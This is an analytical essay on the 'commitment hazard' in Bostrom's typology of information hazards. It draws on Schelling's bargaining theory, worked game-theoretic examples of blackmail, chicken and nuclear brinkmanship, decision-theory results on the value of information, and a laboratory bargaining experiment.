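# Commitment hazards in Bostrom's typology of information hazards

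## What a commitment hazard is and where it sits in Bostrom's typology

A commitment hazard is the risk that learning something true will weaken a person's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. The simplest example is a threat. Suppose a racketeer writes to a shopkeeper demanding protection money. If the letter goes astray, she carries on as before, because she cannot give in to a demand she has not heard. If it arrives, she has to decide whether to pay, and the racketeer can pressure her. Reading the letter leaves her worse off, even if everything in it is true.

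The term "commitment hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways in which knowledge can do harm. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. One kind is the commitment hazard, the risk that "the obtainment of some information" will make someone less able "credibly to commit to some course of action". A draft of the paper (Bostrom, 2009) gives the same definition and examples.

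Bostrom excludes false information because he considers its harms mostly obvious. He also does not estimate how common or serious the harms in his catalogue are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He uses a few stylised examples (blackmail, the driving game of chicken, nuclear threats) to show that commitment hazards are possible, but gives no evidence of how often they occur.

Bostrom classifies information hazards in two ways, by the form in which the information travels and by its effect. He lists six forms, or modes: specific data, such as the genome of a pathogen; a general idea, such as the idea of a fission bomb; attention drawn to something already public; a template that others copy; a signal about the sender; and a vivid presentation that provokes reactions a dry one would not. He groups the effects into adversarial risks, risks to social organisation and markets,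 risks of irrationality and error, risks to valuable states and activities (a spoiled ending, for instance), risks from information technology, and risks from technological or economic development. The same hazard can be classified both ways, but a commitment hazard is defined by its effect, and its mode hardly matters. Bostrom puts it among the adversarial risks, where one party's loss is typically another's advantage.

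### Credible commitment

The phrase "credibly to commit" comes from bargaining theory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about its use of advanced AI, defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future. The pledge is credible if adversaries believe that whoever made it will keep it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds a requirement that the actor bind itself, so that going back would be impossible or leave it worse off. This stricter definition helps explain why others believe a pledge, since they have good reason to trust it when they can see that breaking it would hurt the actor more than keeping it.

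Many threats fail that test. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gave the example of a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The union does not want to strike and makes the threat only to get the raise. If the employer refuses, the threat has failed and a strike would only add a loss. The employer can work this out, and so has a reason to disbelieve the threat. Promises have the same problem. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would willingly swear never to inform on him. Once free, the prisoner would have good reason to inform. Both know this, and may search desperately for an oath that would bind him.

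A negotiator can make a commitment credible by making it worse for himself to break it, in a way the other side can see. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he will pay no more than $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows he would pay $19,000 rather than lose the house. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $16,000 he still comes out $4,000 ahead. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, a net loss of $2,000, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

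Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". One of his examples is a Yale rule that denied instructors the power to change a grade once they had recorded it. The rule protected instructors because threatening them could no longer get a grade changed. Reinhard Selten later formalized Schelling's ideas about credible threats, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*.

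Ignorance can serve the same purpose as the bet or the rule about grades. Someone who does not know a fact cannot adjust to it, and an opponent who sees this has less to gain by pushing. Schelling noticed this too. He gives the example of a racketeer who cannot find his customer at home, and he lists being unavailable for messages among the defences against a threat. He thought genuine ignorance may be the best defence, because it is more convincing than pretence. But it has to be in place before the threatener binds himself. If he has already done so and the messenger is on the way, being out of town does no good, because he carries out the threat and both sides lose. Most of the substance of the commitment hazard was therefore in print fifty-five years before Bostrom's paper, which named it and placed it alongside the other ways in which knowledge can cause harm.

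### Who learns, what weakens, who gains

Bostrom's one-sentence definition of a commitment hazard does not specify who obtains the information, but the passage introducing it refers to "an agent's own possession of some information" making her less able to prevail in a competitive situation. On that reading, the category is distinct because the person who learns the information is the one harmed by it. In an ordinary enemy hazard, someone else learns it, as when a burglar finds out when a family will be home and steals their silver.

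The looser wording covers many more cases. Suppose an employer obtains a union's private accounts and sees that it has no strike fund. The union's threat to strike loses credibility, although the union has learned nothing. Under the literal definition this is a commitment hazard, but it is also a case of a competitor gaining information, which Bostrom's typology already covers as an enemy hazard. The narrow reading seems better, because the wide one would include much of the enemy hazard category and leave few cases that are only commitment hazards.

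The new information weakens credibility, which depends on what other people believe. Schelling observed that ignorance of the other side's commitments can be an advantage "if the ignorance is fully appreciated". A shopkeeper who never got the letter has no protection if the racketeer wrongly believes she read it. If she did read it but convincingly appears not to have, she may keep some protection. The harm therefore usually takes two steps: a person learns something, and the other side finds out or guesses that she has. Bostrom acknowledges the second step only in a footnote on nuclear threats, where the argument depends on one side knowing what the other side knows.

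The opponent usually gains from a commitment hazard, but this cannot be part of the definition, since Bostrom notes that commitment hazards can also arise for a single agent. The harm can also leave everybody else better off, as when an extortionist learns something that stops his own threats from being credible. Bostrom deals with such cases in general by not counting rightful harm as a risk, though he allows that a criminal faces an information hazard *from his own point of view* when the police may learn where he is. A commitment hazard is likewise a hazard to somebody in particular. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes a related point when it calls the ability to commit "dual-use". Commitment lets parties who distrust each other do business, but it also makes extortion and brinkmanship easier.

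### An enemy hazard, or a competitiveness hazard?

Directly after defining commitment hazards, Bostrom says they are sometimes enemy hazards and sometimes competitiveness hazards. Read literally, this does not fit his own definitions. In an enemy hazard, an enemy becomes stronger, and so more of a threat, *by obtaining information*. A competitiveness hazard works the same way, except that a competitor obtains the information and need not bear any ill will. But in the shopkeeper's case, the racketeer wrote the threat and so already knew about it.

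The racketeer gains his hold over the shopkeeper only when he learns, or can assume, that the letter has reached her. Since that is information an enemy obtains, the second step above could be used to defend the remark. This defense works in theory, but it emphasizes the wrong information, because knowing about the delivery would be useless to him if she had not read the letter.

Bostrom was more probably dividing the cases by the relationship between the parties, since a blackmailer is an enemy, while a rival driver in a game of chicken only wants to win. This is a sensible division, but it needs looser definitions than his, under which an enemy or a competitor can become stronger no matter who learns the information.

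The paper's summary table gives another arrangement, listing commitment hazard and enemy hazard as two of several separate subtypes of competitiveness hazard. This inconsistency does not affect the idea itself, but it could mislead someone who uses the classification to choose a remedy. The standard defence against an enemy hazard is to keep facts from the enemy, whereas a person exposed to a commitment hazard may need to avoid learning certain facts and let the enemy see that she has done so.

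### Neighbouring hazards

The hazard most similar to a commitment hazard is the knowing-too-much hazard, in which having some information makes a person a target or disliked. Bostrom's main example follows the death of Stalin's second wife in 1932, an apparent suicide that the authorities attributed to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate, and a court later sentenced them to death in a trial that was supposedly about something else. Their knowledge put them in danger because it gave Stalin a reason to want them gone, not because it undermined a threat or promise they wanted to make.

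A commitment hazard can coincide with a knowing-too-much hazard, as it does for Schelling's prisoner if she has seen her captor's face. She knows too much, and the knowledge is dangerous because she cannot credibly promise to keep it to herself, a promise she would not have needed to make if she had been blindfolded.

Commitment hazards are harder to distinguish from unveiling hazards, in which a market, a policy, or cooperation between two parties depends on a shared ignorance that new information removes. Bostrom's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each does better in any single round by defecting. While neither knows when the game will end, each has a reason to cooperate now so that the other will cooperate later. If they learn that there will be exactly ten rounds, that reason disappears. Both defect in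 the tenth round because there are no later rounds to influence. Both can foresee this in the ninth, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Bostrom files this case under risks to social organisation, which fits in that no adversary gains, since both players learn the same fact and both lose by it. But the fact also destroys each player's ability to make a credible promise to cooperate. In Schelling's account, many agreements are enforceable only because cheating would forfeit future agreements, and the players have just learned when those will end. The definition of a commitment hazard, as worded, therefore covers this case too. The categories differ in where the loss falls. A commitment hazard harms one side of a contest, while a risk to social organisation harms an arrangement that served everyone in it.

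A norm hazard involves more people and no particular pledge. Some norms hold only because many people expect many others to follow them, and true information can upset that expectation. Bostrom suggests that people may do best by being honest where corruption is rare, but that honest people lose out where it is widespread. A truthful report that officials take more bribes than the public thought could push a society from the first condition towards the second. The report would change what people expect of each other, but not their ability to bind themselves.

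### Reception

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* applies the umbrella term "information hazard" to biological research that someone might misuse, and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) applies it to AI systems that leak or correctly infer private facts. In the central cases of both, harm arises when sensitive information reaches someone who should not have it.

The commitment hazard has not received comparable attention. *Types of information hazards*, a list on an effective altruism forum, repeats Bostrom's definition without comment and lists it under competitiveness hazard, as his table does. *Information Hazards*, a wiki entry by Bloom and Alex_Altair on the AI Alignment Forum, reproduces the table, including the commitment hazard, but does not explain that hazard.

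In a summary, the research group Convergence Analysis singles out the hazards that harm the knower directly, notes that they have no settled name, and suggests "knowledge hazards" or "direct information hazards". The commitment hazard would clearly belong to that class, but the summary uses spoilers as its example and does not mention it. The forum post *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* is also about vocabulary, in this case whether people should use the short form "infohazard" for information that harms society at large. One commenter recalled having proposed "cognitohazard" for things that harm the knower, but that word had not caught on either.

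Nobody appears to have developed or criticised the commitment hazard under that name, most likely because economists and game theorists already had the idea and saw no need for Bostrom's label. They study much the same effect, which they call strategic ignorance: choosing not to learn something because not knowing changes how others, or one's later self, will act.

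## Bostrom's examples: blackmail, the game of chicken and nuclear threats

Bostrom gives three examples of commitment hazards: a woman facing blackmail, a driver in a game of chicken, and a country that threatens to risk nuclear war. He credits Schelling only for the nuclear case, but the other two also closely resemble cases in Schelling's work. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that someone under threat does not always benefit from complete information, good communications or full control over her own actions and money. He suggested drastic ways to escape extortion, such as moving somewhere conspicuously remote, getting one's assets legally impounded, or breaking the hand one signs cheques with. Moving away keeps the threat from reaching the victim, while impounded assets or a broken hand leave her unable to pay, so the extortionist gains nothing by threatening her.

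### Blackmail

A blackmailer needs his target to believe that he holds something embarrassing or incriminating and could release it. Until she knows this, Bostrom points out, no blackmail can take place. Suppose release would cost her the equivalent of $50,000 and he wants $20,000. Like the shopkeeper whose letter goes astray, she cannot give in before she hears from him. Once she has heard, paying becomes her best response, meaning the action that gives her the most, given what he will do. Losing $20,000 is better than losing $50,000. The blackmailer can work this out in advance, which is why he writes to her. (He has credibility problems of his own. She has to believe both that he will release the material if she refuses and that he will keep quiet if she pays.)

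She has not obviously lost a commitment, because she never pledged to refuse. A sceptic could say that the letter only exposed her to a threat, and that a definition about weakened ability to commit does not fit the case.

Whether hearing a threat harms the target depends on what the target is committed to doing in response. Schelling mentions that England once had a law severely punishing anyone who bought off pirates raiding the coast. A town under that law could still hear the pirates' demand, but if the pirates knew that the townspeople feared the penalty more than the raid, they had nothing to gain by demanding money. The same goes for a blackmail target with a firm reputation for never paying. She can read the letter and be no worse off, because the blackmailer cannot get anything out of her by sending it or by carrying out the threat.

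The sceptic is partly right, because the target never made a pledge that she could lose. But her ignorance had guaranteed that she would not pay, and the letter removed that guarantee. This loss seems close enough to Bostrom's definition to count, although the wording describes it awkwardly. The letter does little damage if she can guarantee in some other way that she won't pay. Even then, a blackmailer who has not heard of her reputation, or who wants to frighten his other victims, may release the material.

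Such a reputation is hard to get, because on each occasion paying is better for the victim than refusing, much as a union loses by striking once its threat has failed. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes one solution, which is to make a continuing relationship depend on following through. In its example, two players meet twice. At the first meeting, each could gain 20 by betraying the other. At the second, they can settle into a friendly pattern worth 50 to each or a hostile one worth 20 to each, and either pattern is stable once both expect it. If both expect a betrayal at the first meeting to lead to the hostile pattern at the second, a player who betrays gains 20 but then loses 30, so neither does.

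Similar arithmetic can give a blackmail target a reason to stick to her refusal. If paying the blackmailer $20,000 once would lead him to make three more demands of the same size, she would pay $80,000 in all, and it would be cheaper to let him release the material. A blackmailer who knows she reasons this way should leave her alone. But if she expects him to go away after one payment, paying is again her best response.

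Schelling found a literary case in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo plans to execute a prisoner and has no reason to torture him as well. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo finds her attractive and proposes a dishonourable bargain. She declines, and he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. Angelo had nothing to gain from the threat until she was there to hear it, so she would have done better to stay away. Her learning of the threat is a commitment hazard, but Angelo also learned whom to threaten, which is an enemy hazard. Much real extortion probably mixes the two.

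Schelling also thought that being hard to threaten could help people who police riots. A crowd can intimidate local officers, who understand its threats and have to go on living among their neighbours. Outsiders are harder to threaten. State troops put down the Detroit race riot of 1943 after the local police had failed, and Schelling suggested that such troops should avoid eye contact and show no reaction to jeers, so that rioters can see their messages are not getting through. Otherwise a rioter might make a threat, wrongly think it had been understood, and feel obliged to carry it out. This is a plausible reading of Detroit, but he did not test it against other explanations, such as numbers or weapons.

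### The secret ballot

The secret ballot also protects voters from threats, but here the coercer is the one who lacks information. A voter who cannot prove how she voted cannot show a thug that she obeyed him, or a briber that she earned her money. The thug cannot base punishment on her vote, so threatening her is pointless. Schelling stressed that the secrecy must be mandatory. If she were free to reveal her ballot, someone could order her to do so and treat a refusal as disobedience.

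The secret ballot is not simply another commitment hazard. The voter knows how she voted, but the ballot weakens her ability to promise credibly that she will vote as the thug demands. A receipt from the polling station would strengthen that ability and leave her worse off. This complicates Bostrom's definition, which treats a weaker ability to commit as the danger, because whether it is a loss depends on the commitment. A blackmail target would like to be able to commit to refusing, whereas the voter is safer if she cannot commit to complying.

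### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Bostrom imagines a game theorist who has himself blindfolded, so that he cannot judge the distance between the cars or reliably swerve at the last moment. His rival sees this and gives way.

Schelling describes a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, which forces anyone who notices to yield. This driver gives up control of his car, whereas Bostrom's gives up information. Schelling also has an example that involves information, in which a motorist comes to a busy junction where a policeman is directing traffic. If the motorist plainly sees the signal and ignores it, the policeman is obliged to give him a ticket. If he avoids looking and takes a right of way he does not deserve, the policeman may only think him stupid and let him go. Schelling adds that children are skilled at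 not noticing a parent's warning glance.

This table uses example payoffs to show how much the driver could gain from a blindfold. In each cell, the first number is the driver's payoff and the second is his rival's.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Driver goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose both drivers can see, and the rival goes straight with probability *p*. Swerving then gives the driver −*p* on average. Going straight gives him (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.1. If each driver goes straight 10% of the time, neither can do better by changing his odds, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. Each driver expects −0.1, and the cars crash 1% of the time. There are also two equilibria in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves, but the rules don't determine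 which driver does which.

One driver can win the game by putting on the blindfold in full view of his rival, provided both understand that he will now go straight. The rival then swerves, because he gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he does not. The blindfolded driver gets +1, compared with −0.1 when both could see. If the blindfold slipped and the rival noticed, they would be back in the original game, and the driver would be 1.1 worse off only because he could see the road.

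This assumes a lot about what both drivers understand. The blindfold only stops a driver from waiting to see what his rival does. He can still steer, so he might take fright and turn off the road as soon as he has it on, and a rival who expected that would keep going. The blindfold does give some protection, since the rival gains nothing by throwing his own steering wheel out of the window if the other driver cannot see him do it. But to win, the blindfolded driver must also convince his rival that he has already decided to go straight.

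The rival may also put on a blindfold. Suppose both drivers decide at the same moment, and the rival chooses a blindfold with probability *q*. A driver who wears one gets −10 if the rival does too and +1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − 11*q*. A driver without one swerves for −1 if the rival is blindfolded and otherwise plays the original game for −0.1, for an average of −0.1 − 0.9*q*. The blindfold is better only if *q* is below 11/101, or about 11%. If the payoff for a crash is −1,000 instead of −10, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

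If each driver puts on a blindfold about 11% of the time, neither has a reason to change. But each now expects to lose about 0.2, and the chance of a crash has risen from 1% to 2%. Either driver would like to be the only one with a blindfold, but both are worse off if both have one. Schelling saw the same danger for people who bargain by letter. A binding offer takes effect when someone signs it, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. By then, the other side may have signed an incompatible offer.

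The blindfold also has to be visible and hard to remove. A rival who cannot see it will still go straight 10% of the time, and the blindfolded driver will average −0.1, the same as with his eyes open. If the blindfold is easy to remove, the rival may keep going straight and wait for the other driver to take it off and swerve. Schelling analyzed a similar contest after striking railway workers in Japan stopped trains by sitting on the tracks. An engineer could set the throttle to slow, climb down where everyone could see him, and leave the strikers to get out of the way. The strikers could counter this by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but they would have to let him know before he left the cab.

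### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat to start a nuclear war over a modest dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. Schelling's solution was the probabilistic threat, a threat to raise the risk of a disaster rather than to cause it for certain. He compared it to two people in a boat. If one says he will drown them both unless the other rows, she will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, she has more reason to worry, because he might well accept a small chance of drowning to get his way, even though he does not want to drown.

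A threatener may need to create only a small risk of disaster. Suppose that by defying the threat, the other side gains 1 if nothing happens and loses 9 if the disaster occurs. Once the chance of disaster passes 10%, the other side can expect to lose by defying. A bigger risk adds nothing if the threat works, and it increases the threatener's expected loss if the threat fails. Say he gains 1 from success and loses 9 in a disaster, and there is a 30% chance that the other side defies him regardless, perhaps because the message never got through. Threatening certain disaster is then worth 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 to him, while threatening a risk just above 10% is worth about 0.7 − 0.27 = 0.43. Schelling derived the general formula for these calculations.

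The threatener does have to give up some control. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, describe brinkmanship as a deliberate and controlled loss of control. The threatener sets the odds in advance but leaves the result to something outside his power, because if he could still choose when the moment came, he would not carry out the threat. Bostrom's examples are a country that starts conventional skirmishes, which might escalate, and one that puts its nuclear forces on high alert, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

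A threat to start a crisis that might lead to war depends on uncertainty, so information can undermine it. If both sides learn that the crisis would certainly end peacefully, the threat frightens nobody. If they learn that it would certainly end in war, starting the crisis amounts to starting a war, and the threat is as hard to believe as a direct threat of war. Bostrom suggests that such considerations may have led the superpowers to keep their nuclear postures somewhat ambiguous during the Cold War, though he offers no evidence that they did.

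The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 provides some evidence that a threat weakens when the risk looks smaller. The United States had blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately offered to withdraw them in return for a promise not to invade the island. He then also asked the United States to take its own missiles out of Turkey. Dixit and colleagues think two pieces of news had emboldened him. The US Navy was enforcing the blockade gently, having boarded only one ship and let it go after a cursory inspection, and a well-connected American columnist, Walter Lippmann, had proposed the same swap in print. But Khrushchev was learning about his opponent, so this is closer to an enemy hazard for the United States and does not show that a country can weaken its own threat by learning something about itself.

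### Footnote 8

Bostrom takes up that stranger possibility in his eighth footnote. A numerical example makes his argument easier to check. Suppose country A can threaten country B with a crisis that has a 20% chance of turning into war. Each side would lose 100 in a war. If B yields, A gains 10, and B loses 10 with probability 70% and 30 otherwise. Only B knows which loss it faces. Assume that A will start the crisis if B refuses.

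At first, nobody knows whether A would escalate a crisis into war, so each side would lose 20 on average in a crisis. B yields if it would lose only 10 by doing so, and refuses if it would lose 30. If A makes the threat, it has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of a crisis in which it loses 20 on average. Its expected gain is 7 − 6, or +1, so the threat is just worth making.

Now suppose A finds out how it would act, and B knows that A has found out but not what the answer is. If A would escalate, a refusal means certain war. Even if B still yielded 70% of the time, threatening would be worth 7 − 30, or −23, so A makes no threat. If A would not escalate, it loses nothing when B refuses, so it may as well try a threat. B can work this out and concludes that if A makes a threat, A would back down. B therefore refuses, however little it would lose by yielding, and A's expected gain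 falls from 1 to 0.

If A can keep its self-knowledge secret, however, B still treats every crisis as a 20% risk of war. An A that would not escalate can then bluff, with a 70% chance of gaining 10 and no risk of loss, while an A that would escalate avoids crises.

| Situation | A's expected result | B's expected result | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how A would act | +1 | −13 | 6% |
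| A knows, and B does not suspect it | +5.6 | −5.6 | 0% |
| A knows, and B knows that it knows | 0 | 0 | 0% |

So the knowledge is valuable to A, and A loses only because B knows that A has it. A government in this position would want to hide what it had learned, or to avoid learning it if it could not hide it. The table also shows that the hazard harms only A, which loses 1, while B gains 13 and a 6% chance of war disappears.

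The argument works only if A is unsure whether B will yield, a condition Bostrom mentions in brackets. Suppose there were a 95% chance that yielding costs B only 10. Even an A that would escalate could then expect 9.5 − 5, or +4.5, from making the threat, and it would break even at a chance of about 91%. Both kinds of A could make the threat, so B would learn nothing from hearing it, and the threat could still work if A knew whether it would escalate.

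The assumption that A will start the crisis once B has refused is also weak. By then the threat has failed, and with A's reaction still unknown, A would lose 20 on average by starting a crisis and gain nothing. The probabilistic threat is easier to believe because carrying it out brings an expected loss of 20 instead of 100, but A would still prefer to back down. Schelling's remedy was to start the risky action first and continue it until the other side complies, as the man rocking the boat does.

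Schelling also gave reasons to doubt that a government could know itself as well as the footnote requires. He argued that a government's actions in a crisis depend on who is present, which studies its staff have finished, how much it has delegated, and whether someone mistakes a false alarm for an attack. He warned that a government which keeps an enemy guessing about whether it will fight invites the enemy to guess that it will not, so the doubt has to be about things the government does not control. His reasoning, half a century earlier, is close to that of footnote 8. It also limits where the footnote applies, because a leader could be sure of her own intentions and still not know how a crisis would end. According to Dixit and colleagues, the Soviet leadership had decided by 22 October 1962 not to let the Cuban crisis lead to war. The same leadership twice drafted orders that would have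 let its commander in Cuba use tactical nuclear weapons against an American invasion, but cancelled them both times before sending them.

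## When knowing more leaves the knower worse off

Commitment hazards appear to conflict with a standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers a lone decision-maker's expected payoff. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's reason, which is that a person is "free to ignore the observation". But the result assumes, among other things, that learning the information does not change how anyone else behaves.

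### Free information for one person

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* explains the result with a bet on a racehorse. Suppose a woman can bet $1 at even odds and thinks the horse has a 50% chance of winning, so on average she gains nothing by betting. Before deciding, she can listen to a free tip. She thinks the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse will win 70% of the time if he forecasts a win and 30% if he forecasts a loss. If she bets only after a favourable forecast, each bet is worth 40 cents on average. She hears such a forecast half the time, so the tip is worth 20 cents. If she thought the tipster was guessing, she could ignore him and lose nothing by listening.

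I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets it out and finds similar arguments in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. For each thing the decision-maker might observe, she picks the act that is best in that case. Without looking, she has to pick one act for all cases. She could still do that after looking, so choosing case by case is at least as good. In symbols:

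Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here f(j, k) is the expected payoff of act j if she observes k, multiplied by the probability that she observes k. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever she observes.

David Blackwell compared sources of information in the early 1950s. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) states his theorem that one source is at least as good as another in every one-person decision if and only if someone could imitate the second by scrambling signals from the first. So a lone decision-maker never has a reason to prefer the scrambled version.

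Some philosophers dispute the result even for one person. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she can tell from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident of an even number and pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even. She loses. If the hand is at an even number, the same reasoning leads her to bet on odd and lose. She would have done better not to look, since she would then have put the probability at 50% and made no bet. She cannot correct for this by picking the middle position, because on this account she does not know exactly which three positions her evidence leaves open. Whether evidence can work like that is controversial, but commitment hazards do not depend on it, since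 they can harm someone who reads the evidence perfectly.

### How other people's reactions change the result

Good's proof assumes that looking at the evidence does not change anything that affects how well the decision-maker's act turns out. This holds for a bet on a horse, since hearing a tip does not change how fast the horse runs. It can fail in bargaining, where the outcome depends on what the other side does, and the other side may act differently if it knows that she has looked.

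Wheeler gives an example from the game theorist Martin Osborne. Two players do not know which of two equally likely situations they are in. The second player chooses between a safe action and two gambles, each of which succeeds in only one of the situations. The first player chooses whether to cooperate. If he cooperates, the second player gets 2 from the safe action, 3 from the right gamble and 0 from the wrong one, while he gets 2 if she plays safe and 0 if she gambles. If he refuses, he gets 1 whatever she does, and her payoffs shrink (to a tenth in one version of the example).

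When neither player knows which situation they are in, a gamble is worth 1.5 to her on average if he cooperates, so she prefers the safe action. He can work this out, so he cooperates and both get 2. Now suppose she learns which situation it is, and he knows she has. She will pick the right gamble, which would leave him with nothing if he cooperated. He therefore refuses and takes 1, and she gets 0.3.

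She would promise to play safe as before. But once she knows which gamble wins, breaking the promise would bring her 3 instead of 2, so he has no reason to believe her. Her ignorance had made the promise credible. Savage's remark is still true, since nothing stops her from ignoring what she has learned, but she cannot convince the other player that she will.

The information harms her only if it would change what she later does, the other player knows or expects that she will have it, and he acts on that expectation in a way that leaves her worse off. If she could bind herself to play safe whatever she learned, the knowledge would do no harm. She would get 3 if she learned the answer secretly, because he would still cooperate, or if he had committed himself to cooperating before she found out.

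In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) objects to the usual way of describing such examples, which compares two different games, one in which everybody knows that a player is informed and one in which everybody knows that she is not. Neyman argues for comparing the two cases within one larger game, and proves that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if her information improves while everyone else's stays the same. On this view, the second player, like country A in the footnote 8 example, lost only because the other side knew that she had the information.

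This makes Bostrom's definition slightly misleading, since it attributes the danger to obtaining the information. But secrecy does not always remove the hazard, because an opponent may work out that the knower would have looked at the information.

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) show in *'I Don't Want to Know !'* that, depending on the game, giving information to one player can help everybody, help only that player, help only the others, or hurt everybody. In Osborne's example, it hurts everybody, since the first player's payoff also falls, from 2 to 1.

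The one exception they find is the zero-sum game, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss, and only if the players share the same beliefs. Each player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees her a certain amount whatever her opponent does, and in equilibrium she gets exactly that amount. New information may give her better strategies, but she can still use the old one. This is awkward for Bostrom's classification, which puts commitment hazards among the adversarial risks, because they need some conflict but cannot arise when the players' interests are completely opposed. In chicken, for example, both drivers want to avoid a crash, and a blackmailer gets no money by releasing the material.

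### Dividing 100 points

Bargaining also mixes conflict with a shared interest, because both sides lose if they fail to agree. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, used a bargaining game to test whether people will avoid information that would hurt them. Two players, A and B, each demand a whole number of points from 0 to 100. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded; otherwise, both get nothing. B makes her demand after A and can decide beforehand whether to see his.

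If A knows that B will see his demand before she responds, he can demand 99. She must then choose between 1 point and nothing, so she takes the 1. He could even demand 100, since she would get nothing whatever she did. In theory, B therefore gets at most 1 point. She would like to threaten to refuse anything below 50, but once she has seen a demand for 99, she would lose a point by refusing.

If A knows that B will not see his demand, he cannot put her in that position, because they are in effect choosing at the same time. An even split is the natural outcome, but any two demands that add up to exactly 100 are an equilibrium. For example, if A expects B to demand 30, his best response is to demand 70, and if she expects him to demand 70, hers is to demand 30. Poulsen and Roos assume that the players settle on 50 each because it is the obvious equal division, an idea they take from Schelling.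 The size of B's gain depends on this assumption, but a reviewer of the paper pointed out that not looking is at least as good for her as looking if the players settle on any division that gives her 1 point or more.

The advice reverses if A cannot tell whether B has looked, because B's ignorance, like the blindfold in chicken, protects her only if her opponent can see it. Suppose B plans to demand 50 without looking. If A demands 40, she misses the chance to take 60. If he demands 60, the deal collapses, whereas by looking she could have taken 40. If he demands 50, looking makes no difference. Looking and taking whatever is left does at least as well against every demand, and better against most. A can work this out, so he should demand 99 or 100 even though he never sees her look.

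Poulsen and Roos ran the game in 2006 with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. Each person kept the same role for 15 rounds and met a randomly chosen partner in each. A full 100 points was worth about $3.60. In the first of four versions, B decided whether to look at A's demand before he made it, and A learned her decision before making his demand. In the second, B decided at the same stage, but A did not find out what she had chosen. In the third, B decided only after A had made his demand. In the fourth, B had no choice and always saw the demand.

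When A could see whether B chose to avoid the information, fewer than 40% of B players avoided it at first, but more than 85% did by the end. The average over all rounds was 70.7%, compared with 18.2% when the choice was hidden and 11.2% when B decided after A had moved, two situations that game theory treats as equivalent. A general dislike of information, or a lack of interest in it, would not explain why B players avoided it so much more often when A could see their choice.

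However, B players learned this gradually over fifteen rounds, and a blackmail victim seldom gets that many chances to learn. The share who looked away rose by about 3.5 percentage points a round, and B players who had earned more without looking were more likely not to look again. In the hidden version, most of them made the better choice from the start. Poulsen and Roos mention another experiment, on two competing firms, in which many subjects kept waiting to see their rival's move although moving early was always better for them. That game was more complicated, which may be why its subjects learned more slowly.

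The table gives average results for the situations that bear most directly on the hazard.

| Situation | A's demand | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice visible, B does not look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| Choice visible, B looks | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| Choice hidden, B does not look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| Choice hidden, B looks | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 80.3 |
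| B always sees A's demand | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 | 83.5 |

When A knew that B had not looked, about nine in ten players on each side demanded exactly 50, the even split that the theory assumed they would choose. But looking reduced B's earnings much less than the theory predicted. B earned about 31 points instead of the predicted 1, because A players asked for 63 on average instead of the predicted 99.

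They had reason to be careful, since many B players rejected demands they presumably thought unfair. In the version where B always saw the demand, about 22% of B players facing a demand for 65 asked for more than the remaining 35, so both players got nothing. For a demand of 80, the figure was 70%. A willingness to lose money over an unfair demand makes the threat to refuse partly credible, even from someone who has seen the demand. Commitment hazards should therefore do less harm to people known to be stubborn or proud than to the rational players in the theory.

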